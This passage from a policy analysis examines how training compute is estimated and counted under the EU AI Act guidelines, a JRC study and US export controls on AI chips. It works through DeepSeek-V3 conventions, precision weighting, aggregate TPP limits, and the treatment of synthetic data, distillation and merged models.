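Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough to use both. The models came from the database of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks training compute. The two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so a pair one standard deviation above the average would differ by a factor of about 2.1. They call the estimates comparable, which is fair when thresholds are ten times apart. But even an average difference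 can put a provider's estimates on either side of a 10²⁵ threshold, for example at 8 × 10²⁴ and 1.1 × 10²⁵.

They propose requiring providers to report both estimates and compare the geometric mean (the square root of their product) with the threshold. If one estimate is 1.4 times the other, the geometric mean is about 18% above the lower one. A large gap between the estimates would also alert the regulator to a possible mistake or undercount.

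However, the study proposes the geometric mean in its main text and the harmonic mean in the annex's measurement guidance. The harmonic mean is always lower if the estimates differ. For a model with estimates of 8.5 × 10²⁴ and 1.19 × 10²⁵, the geometric mean is 1.006 × 10²⁵ and the harmonic mean is 9.92 × 10²⁴. The provider would have to notify the Commission only if the geometric mean were used.

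Averaging the two estimates is also a doubtful remedy when they are far apart. If they differ because of many small errors, the mean is probably closer to the truth than either estimate. But if someone used the wrong peak speed or counted idle parameters, the mean keeps part of that mistake. It would be better to find the mistake, and the requirement to report both figures makes this easier whether or not anyone averages them.

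Industry and the JRC's experts disagree about which method should come first. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are large AI developers, published an *Issue Brief* in May 2024 that calls the architecture-based formula "more precise and often preferable". It accepts chip-hours for a first assessment or for identifying models that need a closer look. Erben and colleagues mainly recommend chip-hours for regulation. An outsider can check chip-hours against a cloud company's records, and the developer doesn't have to reveal the size of its model or data set, which it may regard as trade secrets. Chip-hours also cover every technique the developer used, as long as it ran on the developer's own hardware.

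That last advantage becomes a drawback if the law counts only some kinds of computing, because chip-hours can't separate them afterwards. Chip-hours also can't separate programs that run on the same chip at the same time. If a developer pays for answers from another company's model, it has no record of the chips that produced them. The formula can assign operations to each stage of training, and a developer can calculate it from its plans, so it seems the better method before training starts. After training, chip-hours are more useful as a check on the formula, particularly for a regulator that doubts the reported token count.

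### What the 30% margin allows

The Commission lets a provider use either method, or any other, as long as the result is within the 30% margin. If a provider reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the true total could therefore be as high as 1.04 × 10²⁵, and for any reported figure above 7.7 × 10²⁴ (10²⁵ ÷ 1.3), the true total could be above the systemic-risk threshold. Conversely, a provider that reports as much as 1.4 × 10²⁵ might be below the threshold.

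The 30% margin is a share of the reported estimate. If it were a share of the true figure, a provider with a true total just over 10²⁵ could report as little as 7.0 × 10²⁴, instead of 7.7 × 10²⁴, and still be within the margin. The margin also affects the two methods unequally when their estimates differ by the average factor of 1.4. A provider that reports the lower estimate when the higher one is correct is off by 40% of the reported figure, which is outside the margin, while one that reports the higher estimate when the lower one is correct is off by 29%, just inside it.

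A provider still has to report its best judgement and document its method, assumptions and uncertainty, so none of this entitles it to subtract 30% from its estimate. An honest underestimate does not change the legal position, because the Act's presumption depends on the computation actually used. A regulator that wanted to hear about every model above 10²⁵ would have to ask for notification from 7.7 × 10²⁴, and would then receive some reports about models below the threshold.

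The Forum's margin is stricter but covers only approximations, such as leaving out minor steps in the model, which together must change the total by less than 5%. The plain formula exceeds that limit for Llama 3.1 405B, where it leaves out about 6%, and for DeepSeek-V3, where it leaves out 11% of the count by Zhao and colleagues. Both omissions are well within the Commission's margin.

### DeepSeek-V3 under four conventions

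DeepSeek disclosed enough about V3 to apply either method. DeepSeek (2024) reports 671 billion parameters (37 billion active for each token), 14.8 trillion tokens of pre-training data and 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. About 4% of those hours (124,000) were for later stages of training. DeepSeek's utilisation figures imply a 16-bit peak of about 989 trillion operations per second, the same as for the H100. DeepSeek trained the model in mixed precision, with many operations in 8-bit, so an analyst could also use the 8-bit peak, which is about twice as high.

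| Convention | Calculation | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Total parameters | 6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion | 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Chip-hours, 16-bit peak, 50% utilisation | 2.788 million × 3,600 × 989 trillion × 0.5 | 5.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Chip-hours, 8-bit peak, 50% utilisation | 2.788 million × 3,600 × 1,978 trillion × 0.5 | 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

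The highest of the four results is 18 times the lowest. Two are well below the 10²⁵ threshold and one is far above it. The fourth is less than 1% below the threshold and would cross it at a utilisation of 50.4%.

The best available total for pre-training is 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, based on Zhao and colleagues' figure of 250 billion operations per token. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, gives a similar outside estimate, about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3.

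The Commission's guidelines allow providers to count only active parameters. The formula in the annex is for dense models, but the annex also gives the general method behind it, which multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each pass. Idle parameters perform no operations, so they add nothing to the total. The best total is 13% above the result of counting only active parameters, well within the margin. Erben and colleagues explicitly tell providers to count only active parameters.

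Counting total parameters is a mistake that the annex's wording makes easy. The Commission defines P as the total number of parameters, and only the word "dense" indicates that the formula does not apply to V3. The JRC study's formula for frozen parameters is also easy to misread. It is (2 × active + 4 × total) × tokens, where "active" has to mean the parameters that training still changes. A few lines earlier, the study uses the same word for the parameters that a mixture-of-experts model uses for a token. Using that earlier meaning in the formula would wrongly give an estimate of 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for V3.

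With the 16-bit peak, the default utilisation gives 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, which is about 25% below the estimate and within the margin. DeepSeek could have defended using the default before training began. After training, it had measured its utilisation at 39 or 44%, and the Commission expects providers to use the utilisation they achieved.

The 8-bit version is harder to judge from the guidelines. The Commission asks for the chip's theoretical peak and doesn't say for which precision. Erben and colleagues do: the peak should match the number format used in training, which for V3 points towards 8-bit. But 50% is a reasonable guess only for the 16-bit peak. Against a peak twice as high, V3's measured utilisation halves to about 20%, and the total comes back to about 4 × 10²⁴. The 9.9 × 10²⁴ is the result of combining a peak from one convention with a utilisation from another, and at more than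 twice the best total it is well outside the margin. (Whether an 8-bit operation should count as much as a 16-bit one is a separate question.)

The Forum describes the hardware method in terms of chip-days and the chip's peak, without mentioning utilisation. Applied as written, the method gives 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3 with the 16-bit peak and 2.0 × 10²⁵ with the 8-bit peak. These figures are useful as upper limits, since no chip can exceed its peak, but they are poor estimates. Under the JRC proposal, the geometric mean of the active-parameter and chip-hour results would be 4.0 × 10²⁴ with the 16-bit peak and 5.7 × 10²⁴ with the 8-bit peak, both below the threshold.

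In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) knew of only two open sets of guidelines, the Forum's brief and the Commission's draft. They object to the Forum's principle that the method should depend on the context, because it lets developers game the count. They accept reasonable estimates, but would require an itemised report that shows the calculation for each activity so that an auditor can check it. They also suggest that regulators publish acceptable methods and error margins. The Commission's final guidelines contain an error margin and two worked methods, but let the provider choose between the methods.

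In the case of V3, this freedom seems to be less of a problem than the gaps in the instructions. The two conventions that a careful provider might use differ by a factor of 1.5. The other two give high totals because they count idle parameters or combine a peak speed and a utilisation that refer to different precisions. The Commission could rule out both mistakes by adding two sentences to its annex, one defining P as the number of active parameters and the other requiring peak speed and utilisation to refer to the same precision. It would not have to fix a utilisation for all providers.

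## Weighting operations by numerical precision

Regulators disagree about how much to count an 8-bit operation, the kind DeepSeek used for much of V3's training. The European Commission gives it the same weight as a 16-bit operation, while the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in effect gives it half. They have reason to differ, because the Commission is measuring a finished training run and BIS is measuring a chip that a customer might use in many ways.

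### The US formula

The National Law Review (2026) describes a chip's total processing performance (TPP) as twice the peak multiply-accumulate rate times the bit length of the operation:

TPP = 2 × M × b

M is how many trillion times per second the chip can multiply two numbers and add the product to a running sum, and b is the length of the numbers in bits. The 2 is there because the multiplication and the addition count separately, as they do in the six operations per parameter per token. Chip makers usually quote 2 × M as the peak speed. Nvidia's H100 peaks at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 1,979 trillion 8-bit ones:

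- at 16 bits, 989 × 16 = 15,824
- at 8 bits, 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The small difference is due to rounding. If BIS did not multiply by bit length, it would have to choose one precision for its limit, and a manufacturer could then design a chip that was slow at that precision and fast at the others.

The two results match only because Nvidia built the H100 to run twice as fast at half the bit length. At 64 bits, it peaks at 67 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of about 4,300. From 64 to 16 bits, its speed rises almost fifteenfold while the length falls only fourfold. LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer without AI accelerators, gets only 3.6 times faster when it switches from 64-bit to mixed precision, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). Because a chip's TPP can vary with bit length, BIS uses the highest TPP that the chip reaches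 at any length.

The National Law Review puts Nvidia's B200 at 36,000 TPP and its successor, the B300, at 54,000. Both chips peak at about 2,250 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives a TPP of 36,000. The B300's higher rating comes from its 4-bit speed of about 13,500 trillion operations per second. A customer who trains at 16 bits therefore gains no peak speed from the B300, but reaches an export limit with a third fewer chips.

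### Two runs of 10²⁵ operations

Suppose two developers each use slightly more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model, one at 16 bits and the other at 8 bits. Under the Commission's convention, both exceed the threshold for systemic risk. If the Commission weighted operations by bit length and took 16 bits as the standard, the 8-bit run would count as about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, about half the threshold.

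The weighted figure is a good measure of how much hardware the runs occupied. On H100s at 50% utilisation, the 16-bit run takes about 5.6 million chip-hours and the 8-bit run about 2.8 million. But the AI Act uses training compute as evidence of capability, which depends on how much a model learns from each operation. If it learns nearly as much from an 8-bit operation as from a 16-bit one, a developer with 5.6 million chip-hours can nearly double the useful training by switching to 8 bits. Weighting by bit length would hide that increase, which an equal count of operations would show.

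DeepSeek compared the two precisions on two smaller models before it trained V3. The loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, differed by less than 0.25%. Published scaling laws suggest that halving the compute of such models would raise the loss by more than 1%, so counting the 8-bit operations at half would have discounted them far too much. The test supports counting 8-bit operations in full, though it isn't conclusive, because DeepSeek kept the most sensitive steps at higher precision and trained the test models on only about a trillion tokens each.

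As evidence for using compute as a proxy, Erben and colleagues cite a comparison of 231 language models in which larger training runs generally went with better prediction. The comparison measured the runs in plain FLOP, so a regulator who preferred a weighted total would need to show that it predicts performance at least as well.

Weighting would also make the compute figure harder to calculate and easier to lower. Developers often mix precisions within a run, so they would need records of how many operations ran at each precision, and the parameter and token counts don't contain that information. A developer just above the threshold could get below it by moving more of its training to 8 bits, which it may want to do anyway because 8-bit training is faster.

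Bit length is still a reasonable weight for chips, because an exporter can't know which precision its customer will use, let alone what a model will learn. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that it wants to limit computing power that "can be used for training or running" advanced models, and for that purpose it makes sense to rate a chip by the most it could do.

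### One-bit models

Counting all operations equally is hardest to defend for a one-bit model, in which each parameter can only be +1 or −1. Multiplying a number by such a parameter either leaves it unchanged or flips its sign, so a specialised chip could skip the multiplication and only do the addition. Erben and colleagues adjust for this with an energy ratio, which cuts the factor of six to about 0.16. With that factor, a one-bit model with the size and training data of Llama 3.1 405B would count as 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the systemic-risk threshold, instead of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost four times the threshold.

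But 0.16 can't be a number of operations. It would mean that each parameter takes part in one operation every six tokens or so, when the model still uses every parameter for every token. The derivation of the factor shows how many operations a specialised chip could really save:

| Step in training | Ordinary model, operations per parameter per token | One-bit model on a specialised chip |
|---|---|---|
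| Forward pass | 2 | 1 (the addition) |
| Carrying the error back | 2 | 1 (the addition) |
| Finding how the parameter should change | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 4 |

The last step saves nothing because it multiplies the error by the parameter's input, and neither has to be a one-bit number. With a factor of four, the Llama-sized model comes to 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, still well above the threshold.

Even four is too low for training on ordinary GPUs, which carry out a multiplication by +1 or −1 like any other. Developers of one-bit models also generally keep a more precise copy of each parameter during training, because storing only a sign would lose the small corrections. The savings come mainly when someone runs the finished model.

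An energy ratio belongs in an estimate of electricity use. If a regulator used it to count operations, the same training run could have different totals on different chips, since newer chips tend to use less energy per operation. The energy discount is also much steeper than a bit-length discount, which would reduce the factor from six to 0.375, one sixteenth of its original value.

An unadjusted count may well overstate what a one-bit model can do, because a one-bit parameter stores less information than a 16-bit one. The discount should come from comparing the performance of one-bit and ordinary models. Until someone has a reliable figure from such a comparison, overcounting seems the better error under the AI Act. A provider with an overstated total can argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones, whereas a provider whose discounted total stays below the threshold has no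 duty to notify the Commission.

The additions in a one-bit model may be integer operations, while the EU threshold covers floating-point operations. A provider could argue that these additions don't count, and an instruction to ignore precision does not clearly rule out that argument. California and New York avoid the problem by counting both integer and floating-point operations. BIS's safeguard for chips is to use the longer input to set the bit length when the two inputs to a multiplication differ in length, so a one-bit parameter multiplied by an 8-bit number counts as 8 bits.

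### Adding chips together

The export rule of November 2026 sets its limit in aggregate TPP. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) gives the definition, which is simply the sum of the TPP of all covered chips in a group. For H100s, 757 chips come to 11,984,824 and the 758th takes the total past 12,000,000. BIS did not publish equivalents in chips, but the National Law Review estimated them:

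| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

This limit is small by industry standards. According to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026), the two largest AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks have the combined computing power of 2.1 million H100s, about 2,800 times the limit.

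Data centres that work as a single pool count together, and according to Morrison Foerster, a digital link is enough to make them a single pool. Suppose an operator gives Chinese companies access to 400 H100s at one site (6,332,800 TPP) and 200 B200s at another (7,200,000 TPP). Each site is below the limit, but if they are linked, the total of 13,532,800 TPP exceeds it and the chips need a licence.

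The sum covers the capacity the operator makes available to companies from the listed countries, which can be much less than the building's total capacity. Morrison Foerster therefore advises operators with several sites to consider keeping those customers' computing separate. It also encourages the industry to comment on how BIS adds up the chips. The comment period runs into January 2027.

Chips in a data centre can need a licence even if their total is below 12,000,000 TPP. BIS reads a 2023 control as already covering chips for a data centre whose main remote user is a company from one of the listed countries. Holland & Knight report that "main" means more than 50% of total compute. If a Chinese company used 60 of the 100 H100s in a small data centre, its share would be under a million TPP, but the chips would still need a licence on this reading. Morrison Foerster consider BIS's claims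 about past arrangements of this kind contestable. If all the chips are the same, the precision weight cancels out of the percentage.

BIS had planned to use summed TPP on a larger scale. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 gave most countries a default allocation of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). It also let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. BIS never enforced that rule and has now formally rescinded it. The new limit applies to the capacity available at any one time, so an exporter can't get around it by spreading deliveries over several years.

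### What the sum leaves out

Aggregate TPP does not depend on how long the customer uses the chips. If one Chinese company rents 700 H100s for a year and another rents 800 for a single day, only the second rental exceeds the US limit. At 16 bits and 50% utilisation, however, the first company can perform 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, enough for the EU's systemic-risk threshold, while the second can perform 3.4 × 10²², which is below even the threshold for a general-purpose model.

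The sum also assumes peak speed, so a badly run cluster counts as much as an efficient one. This is less of a problem for a limit on hardware than for an estimate of training compute, because the customer could improve its software later.

The sum doesn't include memory either. The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, but the H200 can read 4.8 terabytes per second from memory and the H100 only 3.35. A chip running a language model often spends much of its time waiting for data, so 757 H200s could serve considerably more users than 757 H100s, though both groups would be just under the limit. The new control does not cover high-bandwidth memory sold separately.

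Connections between chips also matter, because chips that train a model together constantly exchange results. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) describes network congestion and communication overhead as reasons why faster GPUs alone are no longer enough for the largest systems. Splitting a group of chips between two distant sites will probably slow training, but the aggregate TPP stays the same as long as the sites are linked.

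BIS makes one exemption based on what the customer does with the chips, for computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop. Anyone who claims the exemption has to report the TPP involved.

Most of these omissions make the rule easier to apply. An exporter can look up the speed of the chips it sells, but it would have to guess the customer's utilisation. Duration is easier to measure because a cloud company records the hours it rents out. BIS could have set a limit in TPP-hours, but exporters would then have had to predict how long each customer would stay.

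### Earlier export-control measures

US officials have tried to account for precision and connections before. From the early 1990s until 2006, they rated computers by composite theoretical performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second. The formula multiplied the speed of each processor by an adjustment for the length of its numbers:

adjustment = 1/3 + bits ÷ 96

CTP counted a 64-bit operation as 1, a 16-bit one as 0.5 and an 8-bit one as 0.42. This gave an 8-bit operation 83% of the weight of a 16-bit one, compared with 50% under today's export rules and 100% under the Commission's approach. CTP also counted each processor after the first at 75% or less, depending on how the processors were connected.

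CTP became outdated as manufacturers began to build large computers from thousands of ordinary processors. It was a poor guide to how these machines performed, and mass-market chips kept reaching the limits, so officials had to raise the limits repeatedly.

In 2006 BIS replaced it with a simpler measure, adjusted peak performance (APP). APP adds up the floating-point operations per second of all the processors, counting only operations of 64 bits or more. It weights vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers, by 0.9 and others by 0.3. A computer with a peak of 10 trillion such operations per second thus scored 9 with vector processors and 3 with others. The weights work much like default utilisation values, because vector machines tended to get closer to their peak on scientific problems.

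| Measure | 64-bit operation | 16-bit operation | 8-bit operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTP | 1 | 0.5 | 0.42 |
| APP, before the processor weight | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| TPP | 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| EU training compute | 1 | 1 | 1 |

APP suited weather models and weapons simulations, which need high-precision numbers, but it does not count the 16-bit and 8-bit operations that AI developers use. BIS kept APP for general computers and wrote a separate control for AI chips in October 2022. That control multiplied speed by bit length, as TPP does now, but applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

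Nvidia responded with the H800, which DeepSeek later used for V3. It had the H100's 16-bit speed but a slower connection, so the control did not cover it. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the connection test, and the H800 then needed a licence because of its TPP alone.

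## Deciding which computing counts as training

A chip's TPP covers everything the chip could do, but a figure for training compute covers only part of what a developer's chips did. Besides training the model, the developer uses them to test it, to run experiments that fail and to generate text for it to learn from. A rule has to settle which of these activities go into the total, and in effect it gives each one a weight of one or zero:

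total = (w₁ × C₁) + (w₂ × C₂) + (w₃ × C₃) + …

C is the number of operations in an activity, and w is 1 if the activity counts and 0 if it doesn't. The choice of w can matter far more than utilisation or precision, which might change a total by a factor of two or three. Setting w to 0 for one activity can remove more than 99% of the operations.

### The European Commission's list

The AI Act does not specify most of these weights. One of its recitals covers activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission turned this into a general rule that providers should count all computing that contributed to the model's capabilities, and added a list of cases. Erben and colleagues proposed different rules in their study for the JRC.

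| Activity | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the model's parameters | 1 | 1 |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | 1, including discarded samples | 0 if other models could learn from the data, otherwise 1 |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | 0 | Same test as for private data |
| Training models whose parameters the developer later merges | 1 | 1, with any shared base counted once |
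| Training models that become parts of a mixture-of-experts model | 1 | 1 for the largest, 0 for the rest |
| Evaluations and other diagnostic tests | 0 | 0 |
| Failed experiments | 0 | 0 |
| Training the parent model in distillation | 0 | 0 |
| Training a reward model | 0 | 0 if it is frozen, 1 if it learns together with the main model |

Synthetic data is model output that a developer uses for training. If the data stays private, the Commission wants the provider to count the compute for every forward pass used to generate it, including those for discarded samples. In the Commission's example, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute for generating all 100. The provider would not have to count any of that compute if it rejected the whole batch as a failed experiment.

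The Commission doesn't count the compute used to generate public synthetic data, because it may be impossible to tell the data apart from other public material. A provider can therefore easily lower its total by publishing its synthetic data. The Commission doesn't specify when the data must become public, so a provider might argue that publishing them after training is enough.

The Commission does not count failed experiments, because they improve the model only through what people learn from them. It also excludes recomputed activations, which would raise the multiplier from six to eight. It warns that the list of exclusions may change as the technology does.

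The full list applies only to the 10²⁵ test. For the 10²³ test, a provider counts just the operations that directly contribute to parameter updates. A provider that uses 8 × 10²² FLOP for updates and 5 × 10²² FLOP to generate private synthetic data therefore stays below 10²³, although its total is 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

### The JRC study's rules

Erben and colleagues start from the presumption that computing counts if it contributes directly to the parameters of the finished model. For doubtful cases they ask two questions:

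1. Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create inputs that depend on the model's current state?

The computation counts if the answer to either question is yes. The second question separates material made for one model from material that any model could learn from. A set of mathematics problems with worked solutions can be used to train many models, so the computing that produced it counts as zero, the same as if people had written the solutions.

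The two approaches differ most on synthetic data. The Commission's test depends on who has access to the data, while the study's depends on who could use them. The study gives practical reasons for its test. An auditor can't reliably detect synthetic data in a data set or identify the model that generated them. The number of operations behind each sample also depends on how many other samples the developer rejected. And a company that generates its own data should not have a higher compute total than one that buys the same data.

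The study's rule is hard to reconcile with the Act, which, as the study acknowledges, names synthetic data generation as something to count. The Commission's rule is therefore easier to defend legally, although the study's is easier to apply. UltraFeedback, a data set of rated answers, came from 17 models, and the owners of many of those models have not disclosed how much computing the models used. Under the Commission's rule, a developer that kept such a data set private would have to estimate the forward passes of models whose size it doesn't know.

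The study also sets a significance level of 20%: a developer may leave out minor operations that together make up less than that share of the total, unless the regulator asks for them. The figure is rounded up from 18%, the gap between the geometric mean and the lower of two typical estimates. The Commission's guidelines have no such level, though their 30% error margin also leaves room for small omissions.

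The two lists also differ on auxiliary models, which help train the main model. A reward model, for example, scores the main model's answers during training. The Commission excludes the training of all auxiliary models. The study excludes that training only for frozen models and counts it where two models learn from each other, as in some image generators. By that logic, the study should also count the training of a value function, which estimates how well the main model is doing and usually learns alongside it. The Commission excludes value functions by name. A value function can be as large as the main model, so the difference could be large.

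Neither list exempts training meant to make a model safer. Erben and colleagues advise against an exemption because such training often improves capabilities too, and a regulator would struggle to separate the two.

California's SB 53 defines the computing that counts by stages of training. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) lists these as the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes much the same scope, and neither description includes synthetic data generation. A developer that used 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations for training and 10²⁵ to generate private synthetic data would exceed 10²⁶ under the Commission's method, but probably not under California's.

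### Two cases with numbers

AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, shows how much can depend on a single weight. Before each move, it searched through many possible continuations, using its neural network to judge them, and the result of the search became a training example. Erben and colleagues estimate that the search took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP per move and the training on that move about 10¹¹ FLOP. They describe this as a difference of two orders of magnitude, but by their figures the search took 540 times as many operations.

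They count the search because the positions it produced suited the program's skill at that moment and would have been much less useful to another model. Giving the search a weight of zero would remove 99.8% of the operations, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP with the same proportions would be reported as 1.8 × 10²² FLOP.

The wording of the Commission's guidelines makes this more than a curiosity. The study classes the search as "directly contributing to parameter updates", which is also the Commission's phrase for what counts in the 10²³ test. Read more literally, the phrase excludes the search, since searching produces an example but changes no parameter. On that reading, a language model trained in this way could exceed 10²⁵ FLOP in the cumulative count and still fall short of the 10²³ criterion for being a general-purpose model at all. The Commission could still treat it as one, because the criterion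 is only indicative. (AlphaGo Zero itself can only play Go, so it would be outside the category anyway.)

The second case is Tülu 405B, which the research institute AllenAI built on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. One stage of its training was preference tuning, which teaches a model to favour better answers:

1. AllenAI collected prompts and had several models answer them, including the model it was training.
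2. Another capable model, such as GPT-4o, rated the answers.
3. AllenAI paired useful answers with less useful ones.
4. A frozen copy of the model calculated how likely it would have been to give each answer.
5. AllenAI trained the model on the pairs, using the frozen copy's probabilities for comparison.

The prompts, answers, ratings and pairs could all help to train other models, so the study gives the first three steps a zero. The probabilities from the frozen copy are useless for any other model, so the fourth step counts, as does the training itself. With the usual six operations per parameter per token for training and two for the frozen copy's forward pass, these two steps took

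(6 + 2) × 405 billion parameters × 150 million tokens ≈ 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP

The original model took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some 80,000 times as much. In this case, the weight makes no difference to any threshold. Even if the first three steps had taken a hundred times as many operations as the last two, they would have added only about 0.1% to the total. (Whether so little computing can still change what a model is able to do is a separate question.)

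### The growing share of reinforcement learning

Rules about which computing to count mattered less when pre-training used nearly all the operations. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, took about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, or 1% of its pre-training compute. The estimate is rough because they had to guess the number of examples in each training step. For DeepSeek-V3, all the stages after pre-training took about 4% of the chip-hours.

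Reasoning models have changed the proportions. They learn partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and the developer's program rewards successful attempts. For DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on V3, the study cites an estimate that about 20% of the compute went to post-training. According to the study, its researchers would probably not have anticipated such a shift a year earlier. The study also says DeepSeek was the only developer of a reasoning model to have shared details of its methods or compute allocation, so the 20% is one estimate for one model from early 2025 and can't establish what is typical now.

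If V3's pre-training took 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and made up 80% of R1's total, the total was about 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still less than half the systemic-risk threshold. But a model with 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training and the same split would exceed the threshold, at 1.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the post-training share were just under 20%, the provider could leave it out under the study's significance level and report a figure below the threshold. The level was meant to spare developers from tracking trivial operations, but in this case it would exclude the stage that made the model good at reasoning.

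Reinforcement learning also raises the same problem as AlphaGo Zero, on a smaller scale, because the model has to write its attempts before it can learn from them. Writing a token takes two operations per parameter and training on it takes six, so if the developer trains on every attempt, writing accounts for a quarter of the operations. If the developer keeps one attempt in ten, writing takes 20 operations per parameter for each token used in training, and its share rises to 77%. Under the Commission's rule on discarded samples, all of these operations count toward the cumulative total, whereas a count of parameter updates alone would omit the writing.

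The study would also count the computing used to generate the attempts, since they depend on the model's current state. Under California's wording, generating the attempts presumably counts as part of reinforcement learning, even if generating the same text in advance would not.

### A distilled model below the threshold

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "parent". Suppose a company trains a parent with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It then trains a student with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of ordinary text and 1 trillion tokens generated by the parent. Training the student takes 6 × 30 billion × 11 trillion, or 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Generating the parent's 1 trillion tokens takes another 8 × 10²³ FLOP.

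| What the company counts | Student's total |
|---|---|
| The student's own training (JRC study, if other models could use the text) | 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Also the parent's writing (Commission, if the text is private) | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| The same, if the company kept one token in ten | 9.98 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Also the parent's training | 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Under the Commission's list, the student is well below the 10²⁵ threshold if the company uses all of the parent's output, and just below it if the company discards nine-tenths of that output. If the parent's training counted, the student would be at almost four times the threshold.

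The Commission gives no reason for excluding the parent's training. Erben and colleagues' reason for excluding auxiliary models in general is that nobody knows how to convert the computing behind one model into a share of another model's abilities. Even if an experiment showed that a student gained three points on a test from its parent's data, we still would not know how many of the parent's 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to count toward the student. A weight of one would also count the full amount again for every student, so a company with ten small models from the same parent would have ten models above the threshold. And if the parent belonged to another company, the student's developer might not know how many operations the parent's training used.

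The objection is that the exclusion contradicts the Commission's general rule, because the parent's training contributed to the student's capabilities, which is why the company used a parent. A company could train one very large model, keep it private and sell only its students. Erben and colleagues warn that any definition of cumulative compute gives developers an incentive to design models that technically comply but defeat its purpose.

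Other parts of the guidelines limit how far a company could take this. The European Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, and it lists distillation among the techniques that make models hard to separate. A student made by compressing its parent might therefore legally count as the parent model. The student in the example had its own large pre-training run, so the company has a better argument that it is new. The Commission also counts a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for something essential to a product, which could cover a parent used to generate training data. It can also designate a model as posing systemic risk regardless of its training compute.

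Excluding the parent model's training compute is easier to justify when the parent belongs to someone else. A company knows how much compute it used to train its own parent model, so it cannot justify the exclusion by a lack of information, and only the problem of attribution remains. The company could report the parent's compute next to the student's without adding the two.

### Merged and combined models

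A developer can also merge models, for instance by averaging their parameters. Suppose it trains a base model with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, uses another 10²⁴ FLOP to make each of two specialised versions, and merges them. Erben and colleagues would count the shared base once, for a total of 8 × 10²⁴. Adding up the full history of each version gives 1.4 × 10²⁵, above the threshold. The Commission tells providers to include the computing that trained the combined parameters but doesn't mention shared bases. Counting the base once seems right, since its operations happened only once.

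The two approaches give different results when a developer combines several finished models as the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. With ten models of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP each, the Commission's rule gives 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while the study's gives 4 × 10²⁴ because it counts only the largest model. Any further training is added on top. The study argues that such a combination uses abilities the models already have and doesn't necessarily create new ones. It acknowledges that a developer could hide compute this way, but reports no evidence of this happening and suggests that regulators reconsider if it does.

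This is hard to reconcile with the study's rule for merging. Two unrelated models of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP each would total 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the developer averaged them and 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP if it used them as experts. The Commission's sum probably overstates what the combined model can do, but a developer can't lower it by combining the same parts differently.

### Modifying someone else's model

Most companies that train models start from another company's model. The European Commission considers such a company the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* quotes a Commission spokesperson who said that many European businesses only modify existing models and should not be "unduly burdened" for small changes.

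The limit is a fraction because the operations needed for a given modification grow with the size of the model. If the original has P parameters and its developer trained it on D tokens, a company that trains all the parameters on d further tokens crosses the line when

6 × P × d > ⅓ × 6 × P × D, which simplifies to d > D ÷ 3

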